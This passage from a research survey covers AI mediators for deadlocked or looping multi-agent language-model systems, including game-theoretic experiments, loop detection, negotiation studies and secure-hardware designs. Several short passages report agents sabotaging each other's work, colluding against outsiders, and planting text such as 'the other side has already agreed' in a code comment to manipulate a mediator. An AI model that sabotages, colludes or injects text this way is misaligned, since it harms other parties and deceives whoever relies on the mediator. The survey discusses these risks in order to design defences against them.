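
Two reputation systems, in which players kept meeting new partners and could look up each partner's past behaviour, averaged only 0.32 and 0.23. The margins of error are about 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation, so the gap between them could be due to chance. The improvement over playing with no mechanism is far too large to be due to chance.

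Mediation did worst in the public goods game, where three players had to delegate instead of two. The proposed plans were also weaker there. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the plans made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because GPT-4o proposed bad plans, as did Qwen in the traveler's dilemma and GPT-5.2 in the public goods game.

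One of the paper's sample prompts contains a plan that would fail. Under the plan, the mediator cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma no matter how many players delegate. If one player delegates, the other can refuse to delegate, defect and get 3 instead of 2. The plan lacks the threat that made delegation work in the data-sharing game.

Even a good plan was of little use to a model that didn't delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen, which didn't delegate consistently, scored 0.24 and 0.58 with mediation, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random, giving unpredictability as its reason. These failures to delegate account for much of the gap between mediation and contracts. Newer models have since replaced all six, and the results of the stronger models among the six suggest that current models would delegate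 more reliably.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. The simulation began with equal shares of all six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those with higher payoffs. The models themselves didn't learn. The score reached 1.00 with mediation and at least 0.99 with repetition and with contracts. With no mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because selection removed the more cooperative models. The models that did best under mediation also cooperated with one another, so a user had no reason to switch to one that refused to delegate.

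### How far this applies to stuck agents

None of the four dilemmas is strictly a deadlock, because the players all move at once and the game then ends. The problem is that they make selfish moves. The results from Tewolde and colleagues are therefore the strongest evidence for mediators in cases where the agents have no way to commit to cooperating. Delegation gives them one, because the mediator can make each agent's cooperation depend on the other's.

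The paper also includes a stag hunt, where aiming for the best outcome is risky unless the other players do too. The average payoff rose from 3.67 out of 5 with no mechanism to 4.71 with mediation and a similar 4.79 with repetition. The stag hunt is closer to a coordination failure between agents, but it doesn't involve conflict over which good outcome to choose.

Every player in these experiments also knew all the payoffs. In a real dispute, whoever writes the plan may get them wrong. Suppose agent B has another source for half the data it needs, so it gets 3 when both agents withhold. The mediator's plan offers B only 2, so B refuses. The mistake does little harm in this game because the mediator then withholds for A, which leaves both agents where they would have been without a mediator. B can spot the problem in advance because the plan is public and B knows its own payoffs. In the game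 of choosing between Rust and Go, a similar mistake could cause a clash, because the mediator chooses A's language when B stays out.

Delegation in the experiments was also enforceable, since the software made the mediator's move and the agent could not make another. A coding agent that delegates but keeps its access to the backend could let the mediator choose Go and then continue building in Rust. To delegate properly, it would have to hand over its access, at least until the mediator had finished. Ivanov and colleagues rely on a central program to carry out the moves and mention Monderer and Tennenholtz's suggestion of using cryptography instead.

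An agent's instructions may forbid it to delegate. Suppose B gets 3 from a Go backend and nothing from a Rust one. Delegating to a mediator that tosses a coin between them would be worth 1.5 to B, while refusing would be worth nothing if the mediator then built in Rust for A. B would delegate if it only weighed payoffs. But if its user has forbidden it to agree to any process that might end in Rust, B has to refuse, even though the coin toss would help the user on average.

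Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, but they point out that the bad equilibria remain. If each player expects the others to reject every mediator and defect, none of them gains by doing otherwise. The stronger models mostly avoided this outcome, but the instructions had told all the models about the mediator and asked them to design one. Agents that don't know a mediator exists, or doubt that the others will use it, don't have that advantage.

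The agents also have to agree on a mediator. That was fairly easy in the four dilemmas, because everyone could gain from the same cooperative outcome. In most of these games, at least one plan won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, though the rate was lower for mediation in the public goods game. Agreement would be harder for A and B. Under the same rules, A could propose a mediator that builds in Rust when both delegate, and B could propose one that builds in Go. If each approved only its own plan, the vote would be tied and the rules would pick a winner at random. The random pick would then settle the deadlock, and the mediator would only carry out the result.

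The researchers imposed those voting rules before the game began. In a dispute already under way, the agents would first have to accept the vote and its tie-break rule, and an agent that has locked the other out has little reason to accept them.

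## Language models as mediators: when they step in and what they achieve

Before a mediator can help, a monitor has to detect that the agents are stuck. Deadlock, livelock and impasse leave different traces, so it needs a different test for each.

### Three signs of being stuck

The monitor can test for deadlock by looking for a cycle in a graph of which agent is waiting for which, much as it would with locked resources. If A is waiting for B's test results, B for C's approval and C for A's finished code, none of the three can proceed. A cycle does not prove deadlock when an agent has alternatives. If a message from D would also let C continue, and D is free to send one, the cycle may still break.

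The graph is reliable only if its information is accurate and complete. A monitor can read a file lock directly, but a language-model agent may just write "I'll hold off until the review is in" and stop. Something has to interpret that sentence and add an arrow to the graph showing what the agent is waiting for. The monitor also needs a timer to catch stalls that don't form a circle of arrows, such as those caused by a forgotten lock.

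The monitor can detect a livelock by checking whether the agents' shared work keeps returning to the same state. After each round, it computes a fingerprint of the shared files and task list, a short code that changes if anything in them changes. A repeated fingerprint means the work has returned to an earlier state. One return is weak evidence of a livelock, since an agent may undo a failed experiment and learn from it, but a third or fourth is hard to explain that way. The fingerprint must exclude things that always change, such as logs and timestamps. It also misses agents that, like the dodging robots, make no progress but never repeat a state. Tracking progress, such as the number of tests the code passes, helps detect those.

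A monitor can recognize an impasse when offers stop changing. If the seller's agent has asked for 95 and the buyer's agent has offered 85 for five rounds, the monitor needs no further analysis. Impasses are harder to detect when the agents are negotiating several issues, because an offer can change without conceding anything, as when a seller cuts its price by 2 and raises its delivery fee by 2. To recognize this, the monitor must estimate what each offer is worth to the other side, so an objective model can be useful even before mediation starts.

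### A loop that step limits miss

Developers often limit how many steps an agent may take to prevent endless loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a paper on infinite loops in language-model agents, cites one such limit in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. A limit on each agent's steps can fail to stop two agents that keep prompting each other.

Suppose an executor agent writes a function that reads customer records, and a critic agent reviews it. The critic has orders to reject code that could crash or is slow. Version 1 of the file has no check for bad records, and version 2 adds one.

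| Round | Critic's objection | Executor's response | Resulting file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A malformed record could crash this | Adds a check | Version 2 |
| 2 | Too slow for large files | Removes the check | Version 1 |
| 3 | Nothing here protects against bad data | Adds the check | Version 2 |
| 4 | Misses the speed target | Removes the check | Version 1 |

The critic takes two steps per round and the executor takes three. The developer limits each agent to 25 steps per request, but every hand-off counts as a new request, so both counters keep resetting. After 100 rounds, the pair has taken 500 steps and neither agent has come near its limit. A limit on the number of rounds would stop them, but it would also stop a pair that was making slow progress.

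Searching for repeated wording doesn't help much either, because the critic phrases its objection differently each time. A pair that is making progress, meanwhile, might write "Run the tests again" forty times while the number of failing tests falls from forty to zero. The loop is visible in the file, which alternates between two versions.

Evidence from real agents also suggests that repetition alone is a poor warning sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) examines agents that look for the causes of software outages and finds that repeated steps are common in both successful and failed investigations. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the two rates were 71% and 59%, so seeing a repeated step would shift the odds of failure by a factor of only about 1.2. Approving a bad answer was a much better warning sign, occurring in 66% of the model's failed investigations and 14% of its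 successful ones, a factor of almost five.

The same paper describes a system that instead counts how often its labels change. The system labels each part of the software as healthy, a cause of the outage or a symptom of it, and may revise a label when evidence about neighbouring parts comes in. If a label changes too many times, a controller sets it permanently to "defer", meaning that the evidence is inconclusive. By default, the system also examines each part at most five times, so an investigation of 40 parts takes at most 200 examinations. These rules guarantee that the investigation ends, but not that its answer is correct. For the critic and executor, a similar rule could count how often the check had been added or removed, and call a mediator after the third reversal. The mediator could then ask which requirement matters more, or whether the executor can check the data once, before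 the function runs.

### What a wrong or late alarm costs

If few runs get stuck, most of the warnings from even a fairly accurate alarm can be false. Suppose 10 runs in every 100 get stuck, and an alarm catches nine of them but also goes off in 18 of the 90 healthy runs. Two-thirds of its warnings (18 of 27) are then false.

Whether to act on such an alarm depends on the cost of interrupting. If catching a stuck run saves $30, the nine correct alarms save $270. If each needless interruption costs $5, the 18 false alarms cost $90, so stepping in every time is worthwhile. At $20 per interruption, they cost $360, so stepping in every time loses money. A mediator can lower this cost by starting with a cheap check, such as asking each agent whether it is waiting for anyone, before pausing their work or proposing terms.

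Waiting longer before raising the alarm reduces false alarms but lets losses build up. In the war of attrition over the test machine, the two agents together lose 2 for every minute they wait, and the average contest lasts five minutes. An alarm set for one minute would catch 82% of contests, after the agents had lost 2 between them. An alarm set for five minutes would catch only 37%, after they had lost 10, the full value of the machine. A late alarm can be even worse on a live system, because agents like those in Anthropic's migration experiment may already have sabotaged one another's work.

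### How often language-model agents repeat themselves

The most widely used figures come from MAST, a catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it from 1,642 records of agents at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. The most common was needless step repetition, at 15.7%, and failing to recognise when to stop accounted for another 12.4%. The 14 figures add up to 100%, so they measure each type's share of all the failures found, not the share of runs that got stuck.

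MAST may have little bearing on agents that belong to different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems behind MAST shared a workspace and a central coordinator. It argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, requires a shared process, so it doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own record of the conversation. Such agents can still livelock, as the migration agents did on separate machines, but a monitor would have to look for it in the shared backend rather than in any one agent's steps.

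*Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations between pairs of agents that ran for much longer than in most experiments. A Designer agent made suggestions, and a Programmer agent was supposed to answer only with code in C. Their task was to write "a mathematical game of Fibonacci", which was open-ended enough that they could keep improving it. The researchers tested 12 pairings of seven open models and capped each conversation at 10,000 iterations.

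Eight of the 12 pairs began to echo themselves or each other, for between 29 and 9,730 iterations. Only one pair, two copies of DeepSeek-R1, had a correct program throughout, and that pair echoed for 7,655 iterations. Three other pairs wrote a correct program in the first iteration, lost it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations, and never recovered it. The other eight pairs never wrote a correct program.

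Checking whether the code compiled would have been misleading, because two pairs wrote code that compiled every time but never solved the task. The successful pair scored only 3.29% for compilation because most of its messages contained instructions for compiling and running the program instead of the program itself. A monitor that ran each program and saved the first correct one could have ended four of the conversations after a single iteration.

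These agents had no conflicting goals, and their prompts didn't tell them when to stop. Much of the echoing may therefore have happened because the agents had nothing left to do, a problem that calls for a stopping rule rather than a mediator. Basu and colleagues used one task and ran each pair only twice, and newer models have replaced all seven they tested, so "eight in twelve" is not a reliable estimate for current agents.

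Conversations without a task can also settle into a fixed pattern. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two older models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, using versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each conversation began with one of 50 sentences, and each model then gave 25 short replies. The researchers judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition. One that began with train stations at night ended as a list of local places the speaker liked to go, including the pharmacy, the post office and the bank.

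Maiti and colleagues also built a simple detector. It converts each reply into numbers that represent its meaning, and raises an alarm when consecutive replies stay very similar for three steps. They chose the similarity cutoff by comparing its results with conversations they had labelled by hand, so the detector's accuracy on new conversations is unknown. It would probably miss the deadlock between the critic and executor, whose messages alternate between safety and speed. Comparing each message with the one two rounds earlier would work better in that case.

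Evidence from agents in everyday use is more informal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email, Discord and a file system were prone to conversational loops that used up resources. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background programs with no stopping condition. These observations show that loops occur outside controlled experiments, but they don't establish how often.

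### A mediator that decides when to speak

Rules for detecting loops work best when the monitor can count something. In a discussion among several parties, the signs of trouble may instead lie in what they say, which a language model can read directly. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested mediators that follow a negotiation and choose when to step in.

The researchers adapted six cases from training materials used at Harvard Law School. Each has three to six parties, several issues and a list of options for each issue. In one, a health-care organisation called Hopkins negotiates with a drug company over a new antidepressant. They must settle the discount, the minimum purchase, marketing support, the length of the contract and whether Hopkins will favour the drug over its rivals. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties, each with its own ranking of the options. Before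 every turn, each party privately drafted something to say, and the one with the strongest motivation to speak took the turn, unless the mediator decided to speak instead.

The generic mediator used two simple prompts, one for deciding when to speak and one for deciding what to say. The socially informed mediator looked for four kinds of breakdown:

- Perceptual differences, where the parties understand an issue differently.
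- Emotional problems, such as anger or distrust.
- Cognitive problems, such as fixating on the first number mentioned or considering too few options.
- Communication breakdowns, where the parties talk past each other, turn hostile or stop responding.

The mediator judged how urgent these problems were and scored its own motivation to intervene. If the score exceeded a preset threshold, it drafted three possible responses, rated how well each would address the breakdown, and used the best one.

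The drafts drew on four styles of mediation. A facilitative mediator asks open questions and leaves the solution to the parties. An evaluative one gives its opinion of their positions and may suggest terms. A transformative one tries to improve how the parties treat each other, and a problem-solving one looks for options and encourages compromise. Suppose Hopkins wants a two-year contract because it expects cheaper rivals, but the drug company takes this as a sign of distrust. A facilitative mediator might ask each side what it wants the contract's length to achieve, while a problem-solving one might suggest a five-year contract with a price review after two years.

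To measure progress, GPT-4.1 inferred each party's attitude to each issue from that party's statements. It then scored the agreement between each pair of parties from 0 to 1 by averaging five ratings, which covered their goals, understanding of the problem, acceptance of the terms, tone and way of making decisions. The main measure, consensus change, is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten.

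The measure is reasonably accurate at inferring attitudes. Human annotators confirmed 83.5% of the inferred attitudes, and when they compared two excerpts, they agreed with the model 91% of the time about which showed more consensus. But acceptance of the terms is only one of the five ratings, so parties that became friendlier without moving on the discount would seem to be making progress.

### Where mediation helped and where it didn't

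Liu and colleagues gave the parties different attitudes to conflict. Accommodating parties were open to compromise, avoiding parties put off contentious issues and settled the easy ones first, and competing parties held firm. In a fourth condition, the parties had no assigned attitude. The table shows the average change in consensus, in percentage points, over 30 conversations per cell with GPT-4.1 as the mediator.

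| Parties' attitude | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially informed mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| None assigned | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The socially informed mediator added just over 3.8 points among both competing and accommodating parties, while the generic one made almost no difference among competing parties. Liu and colleagues conclude that difficult negotiations benefit most from socially informed mediation, but the gain is larger for competing parties only in relative terms, because they made so little progress on their own.

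Both mediators did harm when the parties had an avoiding attitude, and the one that responded faster did more. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent intervention can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. The mediators' general instructions to raise any key issue the parties hadn't discussed may have contributed, since this would interfere with a strategy of settling easy issues first. When the parties had no assigned attitude, neither mediator changed the result by as much as half a point.

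The results table gives no margins of error, and the same case can turn out differently from one run to the next, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The harm to avoiding parties is about as large as the benefit to competing ones, so it would be inconsistent to trust only one of these results.

The study is less clear about timing. The researchers measured how long a mediator took to speak after consensus dropped by more than 0.1. They define this delay in turns but report it in seconds. Among competing parties, the delay was 15.98 for the generic mediator and 3.71 for the socially informed one. But the socially informed mediator also spoke more often, and a mediator that spoke every other turn would have a short delay even if it never noticed a drop.

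Faster responses were also not associated with better results when the researchers compared models in one of the six cases. Claude Sonnet 4 responded fastest, with a delay of 2.36, and achieved a consensus change of 4.71 points. OpenAI's o4-mini was slowest, with a delay of 5.47, and achieved a consensus change of 9.34 points.

Another measure compared the trend in agreement on an issue in the five turns before and after an intervention. By this measure, the generic mediator's interventions were more effective than the socially informed mediator's in three of the four conditions, including when the parties were competing. The socially informed mediator may have achieved more overall by making many small contributions.

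GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of each intervention from 1 to 5, based on how well it dealt with the four kinds of breakdown. These ratings had essentially no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that entrenched parties may reject even good suggestions, and that a skilled mediator may expose a hidden disagreement, which lowers consensus for a while before it helps. Both explanations are plausible, but it's also possible that GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings to messages that sound like good mediation. In the main experiments, it was rating its own interventions. A developer who chose a mediator by these ratings could end up with one that writes well but doesn't help the parties agree.

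Trials with real people add little evidence about when a mediator should step in. The Habermas Machine wrote group statements at fixed stages for people with different opinions, so its results bear only on the quality of what a mediator writes.

### Changing one agent's prompt

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of proposing compromises. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents plan a cultural festival. Each represented a community with its own customs:

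- Agent A stood for an East Asian community and wanted a large performance at midday, a banquet at round tables and freedom to film and share the event.
- Agent B stood for a South Asian religious community and required silence at midday, bare feet in sacred areas and strictly separate vegetarian food.
- Agent C stood for a modern Western community and insisted on shoes for safety, consent for photographs and a buffet.

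In each of ten rounds, the three agents responded at the same time to the current draft. A fourth agent then summarised their positions, listed the conflicts and scored how close they were to agreement. A score of up to 3 meant their demands were mutually exclusive, and a score above 8 meant everyone supported a plan that met all the requirements. The researchers counted a run as a success if its score reached 8.

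In the control condition, the summarising agent proposed nothing. In the other condition, the researchers changed only its prompt, so that it also suggested compromises. It could suggest, for example, reserving part of midday for silence and moving the performance, or replacing the rule about shoes with specially built floors and barriers that would be equally safe.

| | Summary only | Summary and compromises |
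|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 | 3 |
| Runs that reached 8 | 1, on and off between rounds 7 and 10 | 3 |
| Typical later scores | Near 5 in the other two runs | 9 to 10 |
| Pattern | Rose and fell repeatedly | Rose sharply by round 2 or 3 |

In one control run, agent A gradually gave up its midday slot and moved the performance to 11:00, but agent B called silence a "spiritual necessity" and the compromise failed. When agents send messages in parallel, each can concede without knowing what the others are about to do. A proposed plan gives them all the same text to respond to, much as a single negotiating text does.

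The difference is striking, but each condition had only three runs. If the prompt had no effect and four of the six runs were going to reach 8 anyway, all three mediated runs would be among them one time in five. The shapes of the curves make chance a less likely explanation than that figure suggests. A more serious problem is that the agent proposing the compromises also awarded the scores. After suggesting special floors, it may be inclined to consider the conflict over shoes resolved. The researchers could test this by giving the transcripts to a separate judge that didn't know which condition they came from, or by asking agents A, B and C to accept or reject the final plan.

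The experiment also shows that an existing agent can act as the mediator. Many systems already have an agent that collects and summarises the others' work, and adding a few lines to its prompt may be enough to make it propose solutions.

Other experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that such an agent can inadvertently favour one side. In one, seven agents repeated a popular but false news story, three careful agents had evidence against it, and a summarising agent gave the final verdict, which was wrong in six of ten runs. In another, a chain of agents chose a treatment for a patient, and one of them, playing a senior clinician, recommended the wrong plan. The agents at the end of the chain adopted that plan in none of ten runs, but in all ten when their prompts emphasised the clinician's experience.

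A mediator could make the same mistakes, even though those agents were looking for a correct answer rather than a fair settlement. It might give the most weight to the position it reads most often, or to the agent described as the "lead engineer". It could guard against this by summarising each party's position at equal length and leaving out job titles that are irrelevant to the dispute. If a title does matter, for instance because only one agent has authority over the database, the mediator should state that authority as a fact about which outcomes are possible.

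### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments compares a mediator that has an explicit model of the parties' objectives with the same mediator without one. The two mediators in *PROMEDIATE* differed in how they diagnosed breakdowns and chose a response, but both received the same background information, and neither had to estimate how much each party valued each option. At the festival, the two summarising agents differed only in whether they proposed compromises.

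Related studies don't answer the question. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that agents in a building negotiation reached a deal more often when they first inferred one another's preferences, but those agents were parties to the dispute rather than mediators. The Habermas Machine does contain an objective model, but the comparison with human mediators tested the whole system, so it can't show how much that model contributed. In *CoopEval*, all the agents already knew the payoffs.

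The missing test would be fairly easy to run. One mediator would work from the conversation alone. A second, using the same language model and the same threshold for speaking, would also estimate numerically what each outcome is worth to each party, and update those estimates after every offer and refusal. A third would receive the true values, to show the most that perfect estimates could add. The cases in *PROMEDIATE* would be a good starting point because they already include each party's preferences. Those preferences are only ranked in order, so the test would need to add how strongly each party prefers one option to another. It would also need a value for ending the talks without a deal.

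The researchers could then judge each mediator by what the final deal was worth to the parties rather than by how agreeable they sounded. A fourth mediator with a deliberately wrong estimate would be just as informative. In the dispute over the computing cluster, a mediator with the weights reversed did worse than one with no model, and it is unknown how often a language model would make a similar mistake.

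## Building a mediator into a multi-agent system

A mediator that does well in tests still has to be built into a working system, with access to the agents' work and a person to contact when it fails. How hard this is depends mainly on whether the agents share an owner.

### One owner or several

A company that owns all the agents can put a supervisor over them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends starting in most cases with an orchestrator, a lead agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator usually sees short reports rather than everything the agents did. If a security agent finds a login flaw that affects another agent's review, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on. Anthropic warns that details often disappear after several such hand-offs.

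A supervisor can mediate first and give orders if that fails. It can read the agents' instructions, so it doesn't have to rely on their stated goals. It should call a person if the instructions contradict each other, or after several rounds without progress. When one agent writes and another checks its work in a loop, Anthropic suggests setting a maximum number of rounds, after which the system calls a person or returns its best attempt with caveats.

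Mediratta and colleagues measured how much a supervisor helps with conflicting coding tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, an orchestrator that saw both requests and delegated each to a subagent satisfied both in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for two agents unaware of each other and 62% for a single agent doing both tasks. The orchestrator cost 1.58 times as much as the single agent. Letting one agent finish before the other started satisfied both requests in 54% of cases and cost about the same as running them in parallel. An owner with two agents may therefore need only a queue, but in a queue of a hundred, an agent could have to wait for up to 99 others.

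When the agents have different owners, nobody can impose a queue or a supervisor. In *MPAC*, a coordinator controls changes to the shared files. It sees the plans that agents announce, but not their private instructions. It reports overlaps and can reject changes that break the session's rules. *LLM-X* (2026), a proposed exchange for people's personal agents, also requires consent to each negotiation and keeps logs for audits.

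It makes sense to keep the mediator separate from this gateway. A mediator that also controlled the files could keep them locked until the agents accepted its proposal, which would make it an arbitrator in practice.

| | One owner | Several owners |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mediator sits | Above the agents | Beside a gateway to the shared files |
| What it sees | All instructions and, if needed, all work | Announced plans, and what agents tell it in confidence |
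| What it may do | Propose, then decide | Propose, while the gateway enforces rules that all accepted on joining |
| When it calls a person | Instructions contradict, or rounds run out | An agent rejects the last proposal, time runs out, or a deal exceeds an agent's authority |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) also treats agents under "singular governance" as a separate case. But this distinction doesn't always follow company boundaries. Two teams in one firm belong in the right-hand column if neither team's manager can overrule the other.

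### One conflict from alarm to final check

Suppose two companies share a program that exports customer records. Agent A's owner wants to choose which fields to export, and agent B's owner wants a compact format. Each agent plans to use the export function's second argument for its own option. This conflict is adapted from an example by Mediratta and colleagues. *MPAC* provides most of the mechanisms for handling it, and the mediator is an addition to *MPAC*.

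In *MPAC*'s stricter mode, agents announce which files they intend to change and wait for permission. The coordinator compares the lists, finds the export file on both and reports a conflict. It compares only the files the agents declare, so it would miss a conflict between different files, such as one caused by B changing a script that calls the export function.

To diagnose the conflict, the mediator asks each agent privately what its owner needs and which of several drafts it prefers. It learns that each owner needs their feature, but neither needs it to be the second argument. If both owners had old scripts that relied on that position, the conflict would be real, and the mediator would have to look for a trade or call the owners.

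The draft proposal gives each option its own named parameter and makes A responsible for changing the function first, after which B adds the compact format. Mediratta and colleagues found that when each agent knew the other's request and could send messages, runs in which the agents assigned an owner to the contested code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because agents find it easier to assign an owner in easy cases.

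**Acceptance.** Each agent accepts or disputes the draft, and the mediator may revise it. If the agents still disagree, either can take the conflict to an arbiter named in advance in the session's rules. If nobody decides before the deadline, the coordinator freezes the export file, rejecting all changes. This prevents the agents from overwriting each other, but it favours any agent whose goal the current file already meets.

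**Compliance.** A submits its change with fingerprints of the file before and after. If B then submits work based on the old version, its "before" fingerprint won't match the current file, so the coordinator rejects it and B has to start again from the new file, as happened to Bob in the *MPAC* demonstration. A matching fingerprint proves that B started from the current file, but not that B kept A's feature. In the trials by Mediratta and colleagues, 23% of hand-offs overwrote earlier work when agents took turns on conflicting tasks. The gateway should therefore run both owners' tests on the combined program before it closes the conflict.

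The mediator should also tell B why A's parameter is there. Giving agents the edit history raised the overall rate of overwriting from 15% to 30%, apparently because they often mistook the other agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task.

These steps needn't take long. In one *MPAC* run, three agents reviewing related code spent 3 seconds on coordination, compared with 69 seconds when they worked one after another with a human go-between. One run against a slow alternative shows only that the overhead can be small.

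### How a working mediator can fail

A mediator can become a bottleneck. If 40 conflicts arise each hour and each takes two minutes to mediate, a single mediator falls another 20 minutes behind every hour. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) identifies the same weakness in MetaGPT, which coordinates software agents centrally. Simple rules can handle routine overlaps, and several mediators can each cover part of the codebase, but some conflicts will span those parts.

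A coordinator crash is more disruptive than a queue. Under *MPAC*, agents must stop changing shared files while the coordinator is down, and it later rebuilds its records from a saved copy and a log. This protects the files but halts work on them. A backup could take over, but *MPAC* has not yet tested what happens if two coordinators run at once. Anthropic points out that agents can avoid a central point of failure by reading and writing to a shared store. They may then respond to one another's notes indefinitely, so they need a rule for when to stop.

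A biased mediator is harder to notice than one that has crashed. It may favour an agent because the two run on the same model, or because that agent's owner is paying for it. The owners can test for favouritism by swapping the agents' names and running the case again. A fair mediator should propose the same terms with the names swapped. This test won't reveal a preference for Rust over Go, or for whichever agent writes more persuasively. Even a mediator that passes may not be believed because, as Kydd argues, a mediator that only wants peace has reason to exaggerate.

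Agents can mislead a mediator about what they want, as in the dispute over the cluster. If the mediator is a language model, they can also try to manipulate it, for example by hiding "the other side has already agreed" in a code comment. *LLM-X* counters this by requiring messages to follow fixed forms, which a gateway checks before delivery. But an agent can still lie in a valid form, and a mediator that reads only these forms loses much of the benefit of understanding language.

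Another safeguard is to set limits that no conversation can change. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows that budget caps and acceptance thresholds can preserve most of the gains from a deal even when AI agents make mistakes. A cap of 100 prevents a manipulated buyer's agent from paying 150, but the agent may still pay 100 for something it could have bought for 85.

Some settlements fail although both sides mean to honour them. Mediratta and colleagues describe agents that agreed on a correct design and then clashed over variable names or quotation marks, or each left the merging to the other. Agents also checked their messages too late, leaving about a third unread and reading fewer than a quarter before their first edit. A gateway can keep the file locked until both agents have acknowledged the settlement, and then test the result. That works for code, but no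 test can show whether two agents have kept an agreement about the tone of a report.

A mediator can also succeed at the expense of outsiders. Suppose two sellers' agents each earn 4 when they compete and 7 when they fix prices, but price-fixing makes their customers lose 10. A mediator that counts only the sellers calculates a gain of 6 and proposes price-fixing. Communication can increase other harms too. Anderson describes an attack in which agents became more capable by using exploits that others had posted on a shared message board.

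Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders in the game as parties with their own payoffs. In this example, the total would then fall by 4, so the mediator would reject the deal. Somebody still has to identify the outsiders and estimate their losses. Auditors could look for collusion in the mediator's records, but agents may refuse to confide in a mediator that keeps them.

### Protecting what the agents reveal

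In the house sale, a seller's agent that admits it would take $225,000 needs to be sure the buyer won't find out. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable model could act as the trusted third party in problems that are too complex for current cryptography. The model would keep no memory between uses, and strict rules would control what goes in and out.

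*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. As a mediator between AI agents, a model in secure hardware is still an untested proposal from 2025 and 2026. It would work like this:

1. Both owners inspect the program, including the model's instructions.
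2. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which program it is running, called an attestation. Each agent checks it before sending anything.
3. Each agent sends its limits and preferences in encrypted form, which only the protected program can read.
4. The model looks for a settlement, and the program releases only a proposal or the words "no deal".
5. If there is no deal, the program erases everything.

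*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar rule to the agents in its negotiation scenarios, under which failed talks are erased and a deal releases the terms and the secret information together. Stephenson and colleagues apply the idea to an inventor who has to reveal an invention to sell it but fears that the buyer will copy it. In their model, tamper-proof programs control the disclosure and the payment, so the inventor can safely reveal everything. Above a certain value, breaking into the hardware may be worthwhile, so it no longer gives full protection, though revealing part of the invention still helps.

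The agents still have to trust the chip's maker, the program and the model's judgement. An attestation proves which model ran, but not that it was fair or that nobody manipulated it. Erasing the records of failed talks also removes any evidence of attempted collusion.

Even a mediator that keeps every submission secret reveals something through its answers. If the seller's agent could keep submitting new limits and learning whether a deal was possible, ten answers would narrow a $20,000 range for the buyer's limit to about $20. The mediator therefore has to restrict how often each agent can submit a limit.

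People seem willing to accept proposals from a confidential language model. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), such a model suggested new terms to pairs of people who had already reached a deal, and both people accepted in 86.7% of pairs. In 73 of 75 pairs, the proposal kept the price and added terms on matters such as payment timing, transfer and assurances. The experiment shows that a confidential mediator can improve a deal, but it didn't test whether one can break an impasse, because these pairs had already agreed.

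Cryptography can sometimes replace the mediator. In the format game, two agents could toss a coin by each announcing 0 or 1 at the same moment, but over a network one message arrives first. Instead, agent 1 can send its number in a locked form that it can't change and that agent 2 can't read without a key. Agent 2 can then announce its own number, and agent 1 can send the key.

Agent 1 learns the result first, so it might refuse to send the key when it has lost. To prevent this, the agents can agree that a refusal means using the structured format, which agent 2 prefers. Agent 2 would want to enforce that agreement, so agent 1 gains nothing by refusing.

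Private recommendations, such as Aumann's in the test-server game, take more work. In a method Dodis, Halevi and Rabin published in 2000, one agent encrypts the list of possible plans and shuffles it. The other picks a plan without being able to read it, and they decrypt it so that each learns only its own part. But if one agent quits halfway, the other may have to punish it in a way that hurts both, so the threat may not be credible.

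In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen designed a version without empty threats for cases where the recommendations are a mix of Nash equilibria and no other such mix would make both agents better off. The coin toss between formats meets these conditions, but Aumann's one-third rule doesn't, because its total payoff of 10 is higher than any mix of Nash equilibria in that game can reach. The result covers two agents that lack the computing power to break the encryption. Gradwohl and colleagues leave larger groups, whose members might collude, to future work.

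| Method | Disputes it can handle | What the agents still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mediator | Any that it can understand | The mediator and whoever runs it |
| Language model in secure hardware (untested) | Any that it can understand | The chip, the program and the model's judgement |
| Cryptographic protocol | Those with an agreed formula or list of plans | The encryption and the software that uses it |

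None of these methods makes an agent tell the truth about what it wants or carry out a settlement.

### Mediating before the agents are deployed

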